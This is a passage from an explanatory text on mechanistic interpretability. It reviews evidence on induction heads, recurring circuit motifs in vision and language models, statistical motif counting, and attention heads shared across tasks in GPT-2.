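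A different mechanism can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2, which adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the second "blue" to the first and copies its position, which is 2. The induction head shifts this position forward by one and attends to position 3. This mechanism doesn't use a record of each token's predecessor, so removing a previous-token head should leave it intact. Predicting the effect of an ablation in GPT-2 therefore requires first establishing which mechanism is at work.

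### The evidence from 2021 and 2022

Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. They multiplied weight matrices together to measure how strongly each second-layer head reads the output of each first-layer head. Several second-layer heads read from the same first-layer head, which mostly attends to the previous token. A software error affected their first chart of these connections, and the corrected chart shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit in this small model is therefore more complicated than the minimal two-head version.

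They then tested the heads on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Knowing which word usually follows which is useless on such text, but the induction heads still attended to earlier copies of the tokens that would come next. This is good evidence that the heads match tokens by identity.

Observing attention patterns isn't a causal test, however. Millière and Buckner warn that these patterns alone are far too weak a basis for conclusions about how information flows through a network. For example, the induction head's pattern shows that it attends to "ox", but not that an earlier head made this possible. Elhage and colleagues ran ablations to answer a different question. They removed paths in which one head passes on content that another head has already moved, and found that these paths mattered little. They held the attention patterns fixed throughout,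 so the ablations left intact the earlier head's influence on where the induction head attends.

Olsson and colleagues then studied 34 models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and proposed a much bolder claim, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. They measured it by comparing the model's loss at the 50th token with its loss at the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

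In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as near its start. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

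That is a correlation, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

new k_j = σ · k_j + (1 − σ) · k_{j−1}

where training sets σ between 0 and 1 for each head. The mixture supplies the information about the previous token that normally requires an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner. Access to the previous token does seem to be what ordinary one-layer models lacked.

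In the same study, Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, all in small models of one to six layers. In the small models without MLP blocks, nearly all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. For those with MLP blocks, they considered the evidence only suggestive. They had no ablations for their larger models, where the evidence was mainly correlational. Other kinds of cooperation between heads might have formed in the same period and contributed to in-context learning.

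Their main ablations also preserved attention patterns, so removing a head deleted its contribution to later outputs but kept its effect on where later heads attended. This is a fair way to test an induction head, but it misses what a previous-token head does for the circuit, which is to affect where the induction head attends. These results therefore don't measure the drop from 0.92 to 0.17 in the worked example.

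In a replication, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how much of each head's contribution a simple description captures. Its researchers replaced the heads' attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones and measured how much of the damage from ablating each head this avoided. For the earlier head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token avoided about 65%, and allowing for matches on the last two tokens added another 10 percentage points.

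In models with more heads, removing one induction head may do very little. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports how much deleting the strongest induction head hurt performance on a copying task, compared with deleting random heads, in each of eight small open models. The effect was clear in two models, marginal in a third, and weak or absent in the GPT-2 family, probably because other induction heads still did the copying. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes many induction heads forming in parallel, with effects that add up.

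Deleting the MLP block in the same layer could do at least as much damage as deleting the head. In Pythia-70M, deleting the block changed the score by 2.16, and deleting the head changed it by 1.41. But an MLP block is far larger than one head and serves many purposes, so the comparison doesn't show that the block performs any part of the induction.

### How much in-context learning induction heads explain

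"In-context learning" has a second meaning, which causes much of the later disagreement. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few examples of a task and the model has to apply the task to a new item. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested both kinds of in-context learning in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task, such as "give the opposite".

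Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly separate. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads of each type and found no overlap in seven of the models and 5–15% overlap in the others. But the scores are correlated, since in most models a typical function vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the top induction heads might therefore damage few-shot learning only because some of them also encode the task. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads, and then did the reverse.

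In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still hurt it badly, and the gap between the two kinds of head widened as models grew. On the 2022 measure, however, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although this difference shrank with size.

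The mechanism suggests why few-shot tasks would be a poor fit for induction heads. Consider the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:". It ends in a colon, and the two earlier colons were followed by "cold" and "short". An induction head that matches on the colon would promote those two words, which are the right kind of word but the wrong answers. The same head is useful in ordinary prose because names and phrases often repeat there.

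This result casts doubt on the bolder claim of 2022, at least for few-shot learning in larger models, but not on the circuit itself. Induction heads may still matter for how a model acquires that ability. In the Pythia models, they appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, just as few-shot accuracy begins to rise, while function vector heads appear at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads first behave like induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suspect that induction heads help function vector heads develop. Suppressing induction heads during training would test this, but they leave that experiment to future work.

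### Copying words and rules

Some induction heads copy more than exact tokens. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their largest model that repeats random tokens and also attends to the right words when the model translates between English, French and German. In translation, the head seems to match words by meaning, since the same word in two languages can have similar internal vectors. They offered this as an example and had no ablation showing that the head was needed for translation.

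Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, ablated attention heads and found that copying tokens and copying meanings mostly depend on different heads. For example, a model splits the word "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is due to recur, a head that copies single tokens should raise the probability of "w". A head that copies the whole concept should also raise the probability of "ax", one token further ahead. They patched each head's output from a text with the repetition into one without it, and ranked the heads by these two effects. The rankings had little overlap. The token-copying heads attend to the next token, as in the standard circuit, while the concept-copying heads tend to attend to the end of the next word.

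They then ablated each group of heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without the token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate a list of words. Without the concept heads, it could still copy nonsense but was less accurate on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Two other models behaved similarly, but the result for Pythia-6.9B was less clear. With 32 token heads removed, models that should have repeated a sentence began to paraphrase it. When asked to copy a Python loop, Llama-3-8B wrote an equivalent single line instead.

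The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since the remaining group can also do it. The induction circuit account therefore has to predict less. Breaking the match should flatten the induction head's attention for any repeated token, but the model should fail to give the answer only when it has no other way to produce it. The circuit is nearly indispensable for copying nonsense, but a larger model has a backup for "blue ox".

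The concept heads also have systematic effects. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 of them from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child", so the heads carried the word's meaning while other parts of the model determined the output language.

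Induction can be even more abstract, operating on variables instead of specific tokens. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies a task in which the model sees several groups of three arbitrary tokens that follow a rule, such as "the first and third are the same", and must complete another group. One set of heads converts the tokens into variables, a second performs induction over the variables, and a third retrieves the token that the predicted variable stands for. According to Feucht and colleagues, the heads in the second set are the same as function vector heads.

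If that is right, part of the dispute over few-shot learning is about what counts as an induction head. The 2022 definition requires a head to continue repeated random tokens. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that some heads that carry task information pass this test, while others attend to the answers in a prompt's examples in the same way but fail it. A definition based on mechanism might include the second group if an earlier head writes the information they match on. In that case, removing that earlier head should flatten their attention, as it does in the worked example.

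## Motifs: wiring patterns that repeat in different places

A large language model may contain several pairs of attention heads wired in the same way as the induction circuit. These pairs are instances of one motif rather than a shared part, because each has its own weights and removing one would leave the others intact.

An ablation tests only the instance that the researcher removes. If she finds ten places with the same wiring and ablating the first has the effect she predicted, the other nine might still do something else. To support a claim about the motif, she has to test the prediction at several of these places, adapting it to each. It is fairer to pick the places by their wiring and then test what they do, because if she picks them for behaving alike, their similar behaviour is no evidence for the motif.

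### Families of rotated detectors

InceptionV1 has a family of ten curve detectors, all in one layer. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying just these ten neurons for *Curve Detectors*. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it, while colour and brightness make little difference.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe such families with an equation:

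f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is an image and f(x) is the list of ten activations. On the left, g rotates the image. On the right, g moves the activations along the list by the corresponding number of places. If the detectors are evenly spaced, one place corresponds to a rotation of 36 degrees. To use invented numbers, suppose an image gives 8 for the second detector and 2 for the first and third. Rotating the image by 36 degrees should then give 8 for the third detector and 2 for the second and fourth.

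The weights follow a similar rule. If T rotates both an earlier detector a and a later detector b by the same angle, then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

so the weight depends only on the angle between the two detectors. Say that the later detector at 0 degrees has a weight of +1 from the earlier detector at 0 degrees and −0.5 from the one at 180. The later detector at 90 degrees should then have +1 from the earlier one at 90 and −0.5 from the one at 270. Four earlier and four later detectors have 16 connections but only four relative angles, so the weights into one later detector predict the weights into the other three. Each connection is really a grid of 5 × 5 weights covering nearby positions in the image, and the pattern inside the grid should rotate as well.

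Olah and colleagues found this structure in InceptionV1, but illustrated it with four detectors they chose for their clean weights and even spacing. They warn that a member of a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which someone relying on the rule would miss.

The family as a whole follows the rule, but not exactly. Cammarata and colleagues took images that excited one detector, rotated them and recorded all ten neurons. As one neuron stopped firing, another started, as the rule predicts. However, the family leaves two large gaps in the orientations it covers, partly because other neurons in the layer, which respond to curves in two orientations, help to fill them. Assuming a step of 36 degrees throughout would therefore give the wrong orientation for some members. A barely visible change to a drawn curve can also shift a neuron's activation by several standard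 deviations, so the rule presumably predicts average responses much better than the response to any particular image.

Another way to test a description of a circuit is to build a network from it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built a small network by hand, based on their understanding of how trained curve detectors work. Its responses to drawn curves approximated those of the trained neurons over a range of sizes and orientations, but it handled colours and textures poorly. The description therefore captures the core of the computation but leaves out part of what the trained neurons do.

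Some patterns also recur in different layers. An early layer of InceptionV1 combines detectors for small curves into a detector for small circles, and a later layer combines detectors for large curves into one for large circles in the same way. Olah and colleagues point out that one pattern of weights also appears with its inputs and outputs exchanged. To detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, the network builds oriented detectors from inputs that have no orientation, and the weights rotate from one detector to the next. To detect a spot of colour surrounded by the opposite colour, it uses the reversed pattern to combine oriented detectors into one without an orientation.

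They also tested the idea on a different network, an image classifier whose design forced half of the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. If the families in InceptionV1 were rotated copies of one feature, this network should learn similar features, and it did learn detectors for curves, object boundaries and the direction of fur. They did not tune the network, and its accuracy was very poor. They also judged the match by eye, so the result is encouraging evidence rather than a measurement.

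### Detecting cases separately and then combining them

A rotated family has many detectors for the same kind of thing, but a classifier often needs a single answer whatever the orientation. Olah and colleagues describe a motif that provides one, which they call unioning over cases. In the dog-head circuit, two mirrored pathways stay separate over three layers before they combine. For example, neurons that detect a head with a neck respond to a head on one side in the left-facing pathway and on the other side in the right-facing one.

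The network could have used a simpler method, such as looking for eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. Removing individual detectors should distinguish the two methods. With separate pathways for each direction, removing a left-facing detector should make the final neuron worse at detecting left-facing heads but not right-facing ones. Because the pathways inhibit each other, the response to some right-facing heads might even rise. With the simpler method, removing an eye detector should harm detection of both directions about equally.

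Olah and colleagues had not yet tested the circuit by editing the weights when they described it. They noted that some information about parts of the head reaches the later detectors without going through either pathway, so removing a pathway might do less damage than the simple account predicts.

Like the dog-head circuit, some line detectors in InceptionV1 combine cases. They respond more strongly when the colours on the two sides of the line differ, whichever colours they are, and they take input from separate colour-contrast detectors for different hues. A researcher who understood the dog-head circuit could predict that removing the detector for one pair of hues would weaken the response to lines between those hues but not to lines between other hues. Checking both circuits would test the motif on two different sets of features.

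### Lookbacks in language models

Language models have motifs too, and causal tests support one of them in more than one instance. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories in which one character fills a container with a drink and then a second character fills another container with a different drink. They asked the models what a character believed a container held.

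In a lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information to two positions in the text. One copy, the address, sits beside information that may be useful later, called the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to the later position where the model uses the payload. An attention head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address. Their dot product is high, so the head attends to the address and copies the payload from there to the pointer's position. In the induction circuit, by contrast, a head copies a token's identity only to the following position, and no copy is needed at the token's second occurrence.

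The references in these stories are order numbers, which record whether something came first or second. The model uses two lookbacks in succession:

| Lookback | Address and pointer | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | the order numbers of the character and the container | the order number of the drink |
| Answer | the order number of the drink | the word for the drink |

To test the second lookback, Prakash and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final token from one story into another. In the story that received the copy, the first drink was beer, the second was coffee and the correct answer was "coffee". The source story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so its correct answer was its first drink, tea.

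If the copied vector contains the word "tea", the answer should become "tea". But if it contains a pointer to the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is not the answer to either story. In Llama-3-70B, patching any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea" in all 80 cases. So the vector first contains the pointer, and the model replaces it with the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56. "Beer" is particularly good evidence for a pointer because a patch that only carried over the other story's answer could not have produced it.

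A similar test supported the binding lookback. Prakash and colleagues replaced the vectors at the drink words in layers 33 to 38, which should swap the addresses and payloads of the two drinks, and the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". They also describe a third lookback, which the model uses when a story states that one character can see what the other is doing.

This is some of the best evidence so far for a motif in a large language model, but the range of inputs is narrow. The 80 cases in each experiment had the same structure, and the researchers included only stories that the model answered correctly. They report similar mechanisms in two other models and on a second set of stories. These results leave open whether the same account would hold for a long novel or a list of facts with no characters.

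### Counting patterns in a graph

Researchers found rotated detectors and lookbacks by studying particular behaviours closely. They can also look for motifs statistically, without any prior idea of what the network does. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, developed this method for networks as different as genes, neurons, food webs and electronic chips. They represent a network as a graph, with nodes for the parts and arrows for the connections, and count every subgraph of three or four nodes.

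A raw count means little, because some patterns would be common by chance. Milo and colleagues therefore shuffle the connections many times, keeping the number of arrows into and out of every node the same, and count again. The comparison is

z = (observed count − random mean) / random standard deviation

By their definition, a pattern is a motif only if fewer than 1% of the shuffled networks contain it at least as often as the real network does. It must also occur at least four times in the real network, each time with a completely different set of nodes.

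The most famous motif is the feed-forward loop, in which X connects to Y, Y connects to Z, and X also connects directly to Z. Despite the name, it contains no cycle. The gene network of the bacterium *E. coli* has 40 feed-forward loops, while shuffled versions of the network average about 7, with a standard deviation of 3. The published z-score is 10.

A network of five parts is small enough to do the whole calculation by hand. Let its connections be A→B, A→C, B→C and D→E. The first three form one feed-forward loop. Only four arrangements, including the original, give every part the same number of incoming and outgoing connections:

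| Arrangement | Connections | Feed-forward loops |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A→B, A→C, B→C, D→E | 1 |
| First alternative | A→B, A→C, B→E, D→C | 0 |
| Second alternative | A→B, A→E, B→C, D→C | 0 |
| Third alternative | A→C, A→E, B→C, D→B | 0 |

If all four are equally likely, the random mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. So z is (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or 1.7. One shuffled network in four has at least as many loops as the original, which is well above the 1% cut-off.

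If we take 16 separate copies of this network and shuffle each one internally, the observed count is 16, the random mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.7. This raises z to 6.9, even though every copy has the same wiring. Milo and colleagues likewise found that motifs tend to be more significant in larger networks. A higher z in a bigger model therefore doesn't show that the model relies on the pattern more.

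### Why frequency doesn't show function

Milo and colleagues suggest that a feed-forward loop might filter out brief signals. Suppose Z switches on only when both X and Y are on, and Y needs three steps of continuous input from X. If X is on for two steps, neither Y nor Z switches on. If X stays on for longer, Z switches on, then switches off as soon as X does. But if Z needs only one of its two inputs, the same wiring makes it respond at once to even the briefest signal.

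This function is hard to transfer to a transformer, where each part runs only once while the model processes a token, so there is no long or short signal to distinguish. A loop could still do several things, such as strengthen or cancel a direct effect. Let Y = c·X and Z = 2·X + Y, so that Z = (2 + c)·X. If c is 1, the indirect path through Y raises the total effect of X on Z from 2 to 3. If c is −2, the two paths cancel and the effect is 0. Ablating Y leaves an effect of 2, which is a fall in the first case and a rise in the second, so an intervention can distinguish the two cases while a count of loops can't.

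Attribution graphs contain loops of this shape. Such a graph records which features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published several, including one for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote the answer "Austin", and the Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. If the same features appeared in graphs for 20 different prompts about Dallas, they would form one instance of the loop that the model uses 20 times. Counting 20 loops would confuse reuse of a part with repetition of a pattern. The rule that instances must share no nodes prevents this mistake.

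Depending on the random network used for comparison, a high count of feed-forward loops in an attribution graph may mean only that connections tend to cluster. There are 13 ways to connect three nodes with arrows, but connections in an attribution graph run only forward, from earlier layers to later ones, which rules out the nine patterns that contain a cycle. The other four are a chain, one node feeding two others, two nodes feeding a third, and the feed-forward loop. Only the feed-forward loop connects every pair of nodes, so any three nodes that are all connected to one another must form one.

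An ordinary shuffle ignores the order of the layers. In the five-part example, suppose the parts sit in successive layers from A to E. Every alternative arrangement then has a connection running backwards, from D to B or C, which a forward-only graph can't contain. Only the original arrangement is allowed, so the random mean is 1 and the loop is no more common than expected. In the 16 copies, the z of 6.9 no longer holds, because the random mean equals the observed count and the standard deviation is zero. But if D comes before A, with the same connections, all four arrangements run forward and the z is still 6.9.

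The number of loops also depends on which connections a researcher keeps. In a transformer, every part can read the output of all parts in earlier layers through the residual stream. With one part in each of 100 layers and every possible connection included, there are 161,700 feed-forward loops, and shuffling the connections while keeping them all running forward could not change that number. Researchers therefore have to choose a cut-off and discard weaker connections before counting. A convincing count of loops in attribution graphs would have to hold up under several cut-offs and be compared with shuffles that keep every connection running forward, preferably across a similar number of layers.

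Comparing a network with even a well-chosen random one can identify only unusually frequent patterns. Milo and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss an important pattern that isn't statistically significant, and that some motifs may be by-products of the constraints under which a network evolved.

### Changing the wiring to find its effect

Researchers can test the function of a wiring pattern more directly by training networks with and without it. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, did this exhaustively for very small recurrent networks, in which signals can return to neurons they have already passed through. There are 64 ways to wire three neurons and 4,096 ways to wire four, ignoring connections from a neuron to itself. They trained each network on every possible rule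 for turning three or four on-or-off inputs into one on-or-off output, with ten random starting points for each combination of network and rule.

Most networks learned few of the rules perfectly. Networks with short cycles, in which a signal returns to its starting point after two or three steps, did much better. They were also often the sparsest networks that could learn a given rule, so the cycles weren't just a side effect of having more connections. Adding short cycles also improved performance in larger networks, by more than in comparison networks without cycles.

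This is much stronger evidence of function than a count, because the experimenters controlled the wiring. But a network that fails from ten starting points might succeed from an eleventh, and the finding doesn't apply to a single pass through a transformer, which contains no cycles. The same method could test feed-forward loops if someone trained forward-only networks with the same number of connections but different numbers of these loops.

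Understanding two motifs separately may also not be enough to predict what they do together. Dehghani (2026), in *Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs of Biological Neuronal Networks*, modelled two motifs from brain circuits. In one, the total activity of a group of cells scales down each cell's response. In the other, two groups compete until one wins. He reduced the motifs to four and eight states, respectively, and calculated every change that any sequence of inputs could produce.

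When the winner of the competition set the scaling, a sequence of two inputs could make the combined system alternate between two states, with the scaling and the inhibition of the winner's circuit changing together. No single input could produce this joint alternation, and it did not occur when the two motifs ran side by side without a connection. These are small abstract models rather than trained networks, but they are a clear counterexample to the idea that describing each motif is always enough to explain the whole system.

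### Dynamical motifs that several tasks share

The word "motif" can also refer to a pattern in a network's activity over time. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained each recurrent network on 15 tasks modelled on animal experiments, with an input indicating which task to do. In one task, the network sees a direction, remembers it during a delay and then responds in the same direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction.

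Leaving out noise, the network's state h, the list of all its units' activities, changes according to

τ · dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec·h + W_in·u + b)

where u is the input, W_rec and W_in are weights, b is a constant, τ sets the speed and σ is a simple nonlinear function. At a fixed point, the right-hand side is zero and the state stays where it is. A network can remember a direction with a ring of fixed points, called a ring attractor. If something pushes the state off the ring, it returns, but nothing moves it along the ring, so its position there stores an angle.

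To find out whether two tasks used the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues mixed the inputs for the two tasks:

u = (1 − α)·u_1 + α·u_2

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and located the fixed points at each step. One ring moved smoothly from its position in the first task to its position in the second. If the tasks had separate rings, one should have vanished and another appeared somewhere else. Several tasks that involved remembering a direction shared a ring in this way, and two that required remembering only a category shared a pair of fixed points.

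Not every computation was shared. Three tasks each had a stage with a computation so distinctive that its activity pattern did not group with any other task's, and the same few tasks stood out across different network designs. Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so sharing was not simply a way to save space.

Although a ring that two tasks share is called a motif, it is a single part of the network rather than two instances of a pattern, so removing it should harm both tasks. In networks whose units can only have positive activity, each dynamical motif depends on an identifiable cluster of units. When Driscoll and colleagues removed such clusters, the damage affected the tasks that relied on the missing computation rather than all tasks. In networks whose units can also have negative activity, the clusters still exist but do not correspond to individual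 units, so deleting a few units would not cleanly remove one motif.

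## The same attention heads in different tasks

Many of the 15 tasks that Driscoll and colleagues gave their networks share an obvious step, such as remembering a direction. The tasks a language model learns to predict text, such as completing names and recalling colours, have less obviously in common, and the model could easily learn each one separately.

Merullo and colleagues looked for shared parts in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 language model with 384 attention heads. Their 2023 study is now mostly of historical interest because it covers a few tasks in one small model. But it is still an unusually full account of one set of heads working in two tasks, and later studies of reuse usually start from it.

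### Choosing a name and choosing a colour

In the name task, the right answer is the name that has occurred only once, so a prompt that has already mentioned Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to" should continue with "Matthew". In the colour task, the prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table and end with a question about the pencil's colour. This prompt starts with a solved example so that the model answers with a colour.

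GPT-2 Medium ranked the right name higher on all 1,000 prompts of the name task. On the colour task, it always answered with one of the three colours on the table, but the answer was right only 49.6% of the time.

The two circuits follow nearly the same steps:

| Step | Name task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | "Robert" occurs twice | "pencil" occurs twice |
| Direct the copying | inhibition heads turn attention away from "Robert" | content gatherer heads turn attention towards the pencil's colour |
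| Copy | mover heads copy "Matthew" | mover heads copy "blue" |
| Lower a rival answer | a negative mover head lowers the logit of "Robert" | the same head does almost nothing |

Induction heads and duplicate token heads detect the repetition by attending from a word to its earlier occurrence. Mover heads attend from the last position in the prompt to the candidate answers and raise the logit of whichever candidate they attend to. The middle step determines the answer by changing the mover heads' queries, and therefore which candidate they attend to.

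To separate these steps, Merullo and colleagues used path patching, which isolates one route through the network. Ordinary activation patching would not have separated them, since an early head can change the answer by changing several later ones. They ran the model on two prompts with different answers and saved the activations. In a third run, they replaced one head's output with its output from the other prompt and held every other head at its saved value, except the receiving heads they wanted to study. In a fourth run, they inserted the receiving heads' new outputs and measured the change in the logit difference. They began with routes that lead straight to the logits, which identified the mover heads. They then looked for the heads that most affect the movers' queries, and worked backwards from there.

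When the content gatherer heads were blocked from attending to the words of the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what the model would get by picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%. A further test showed that attention to the repeated object ("pencil") mattered, while blocking attention to the word "color" did not lower accuracy.

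Inhibition heads and content gatherers push in opposite directions, but they can have exactly the same effect. Suppose a mover head gives all three colours a score of 0, so each receives a third of its attention (the numbers are invented). If content gatherers add 2 to the score for blue, its share becomes

exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1 + 1) = 0.79

If inhibition heads instead subtract 2 from the scores for black and yellow, the share of blue becomes

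1 / (1 + exp(−2) + exp(−2)) = 0.79

The results match because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 2 from all three scores would not change the softmax's output.

In GPT-2 Medium, the inhibition heads are active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours on the table and the answer to the solved example. Merullo and colleagues found that replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%, so the heads had been slightly reducing it. The negative mover head mostly attended to the first token of the prompt and gave less than 5% of its attention to the colour words.

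The two circuits share 25 of their 32 heads (78%). Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover matter only for names, and three content gatherers matter only for colours. The colour circuit contains 86% of the name circuit's 29 heads.

The shared heads aren't equally important in both tasks. One mover head accounts for 28% of the logit difference in the colour task, while a different one matters much more in the name task.

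### Repairing one circuit with knowledge of the other

If the model fails at the colour task because the inhibition heads attend to the wrong places, correcting their attention should help. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. For a question about the blue pencil, these are "black" and "yellow".

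| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on the colour task |
|---|---|
| none | 49.6% |
| the negative mover head | 78.1% |
| the three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| all four | 93.7% |

The adjustment introduced no new mistakes, so out of 1,000 prompts it corrected 441 of the 504 that the model had got wrong.

This is less impressive than it looks, because the adjustment required the experimenters to know which colours were wrong. The model could not have had this help in normal use. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong answers was very likely to raise accuracy whether or not the two tasks share a circuit.

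The changes in later heads are much better evidence. In the name circuit, inhibition heads reduce the attention that mover heads give to the wrong candidate. If the same arrangement exists in the colour task, adjusting the inhibition heads should make the movers attend less to the wrong colours, without any direct change to the movers. On prompts the model already got right, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour stayed high or rose. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Heads that had mattered most to the logits before the adjustment also tended to gain most from it, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

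An account of the inhibition heads from the name task predicted which heads would change on colour prompts and in which direction, but not by how much. This is a systematic effect because the account was developed without using the colour prompts. However, one of the inhibition heads directly lowers the model's scores for the words it attends to, so some of the gain in accuracy did not come through the mover heads.

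Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Medium can't direct its inhibition heads in the colour task because information about which object the question concerns may arrive too late for those heads to use. The content gatherers, which supply this information, are in layers 11 to 13, while the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. In a deeper model, later heads might be able to perform the inhibition.

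### Tasks that share much less

Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because its solution seemed to resemble the one for the names task, so the 78% overlap can't be used to estimate the overlap between two randomly chosen tasks. We also can't tell from it how much more these two tasks overlap than any other pair would.

For contrast, they examined a task in which the model must complete a range of years, such as a war that lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any ending above 32 is acceptable. MLP blocks do most of the number comparison. Of the 18 components in this circuit, four (22%) also belong to the colour circuit and three (17%) to the name circuit. The overlap consists mostly of induction heads, which presumably respond to repetition here as they do in other tasks.

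Naming a country's capital is an intermediate case because the model finds the answer differently than in the name and colour tasks, but uses some of the same heads to move it to the end of the prompt. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so if the country is France, early MLP blocks have to add information about it at the position of "France". Later heads then move "Paris" to the end of the prompt. The name and colour tasks also use four of these seven mover heads, but those four make up only a quarter of the capital circuit's 16 components.

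The overlap also shrank in larger versions of GPT-2. When Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for names with the ten most important for colours, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. This test is stricter than the one for GPT-2 Medium, because ten heads are less than 1% of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. Of the top ten heads for names in GPT-2 XL, four were also mover heads on colour prompts, and one was a negative mover in both tasks. These five heads keep their function but are not among the ten most important for colours, perhaps because a larger model has more heads that can do the copying.

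Two tasks can therefore share a method without sharing their most important parts. As with any motif, a description of a mover head would still be useful for both tasks in GPT-2 XL. But removing the mover heads that matter most for the names task might barely affect performance on the colour task.

### Sequences, languages and styles of prompt

Reuse should be easier to find when tasks have the same abstract structure. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) compares three such tasks in GPT-2 Small: continuing a sequence of numerals, of number words and of months. The sequences appear inside ordinary text. For example, one prompt lists people born in February, March and April, and the model has to give the next person's month of birth.

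To find each circuit, they removed one component at a time and kept it out if the model retained at least 80% of its original logit difference. They replaced a removed component's output with its average on prompts whose sequences were scrambled, such as "8 1 4" in place of "1 2 3". This preserved the information that numbers were present but not their order. They then removed the important heads from the circuits one by one and measured the loss of performance:

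| Head removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| head 1 in layer 0 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| head 4 in layer 4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| head 11 in layer 7 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| head 1 in layer 9 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

All four heads matter to all three tasks, but to different degrees. Removing the head in layer 4 reduces performance by about a third on numerals and by almost three-quarters on months. Knowing only that the head is part of the circuit would not be enough to predict this difference.

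Lan and colleagues propose that the head in layer 4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence. They tested this with prompts where the months were in order and the numerals were not. The head attended from months to earlier months, but not from numerals to earlier numerals. The head in layer 7 seems to bring this information to the last token, and the one in layer 9 attends to the most recent member of the sequence. The MLP block in layer 9 then does most of the computation that finds the next member, and removing it reduces performance by more than 90%. The ablations show that these parts matter, but the evidence for the heads' proposed roles is mostly their attention patterns, which are weaker evidence. Lan and colleagues also found a similar shared circuit in Llama-2-7B, and report that it affects the continuation of Spanish number words and months.

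Translation is a cleaner way to change the words of a task while keeping its structure. *The Same But Different* (2024) translated the name task into Chinese and examined whether the same heads matter and have the same roles in both languages. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that models can use the same components for a name prompt and its translation.

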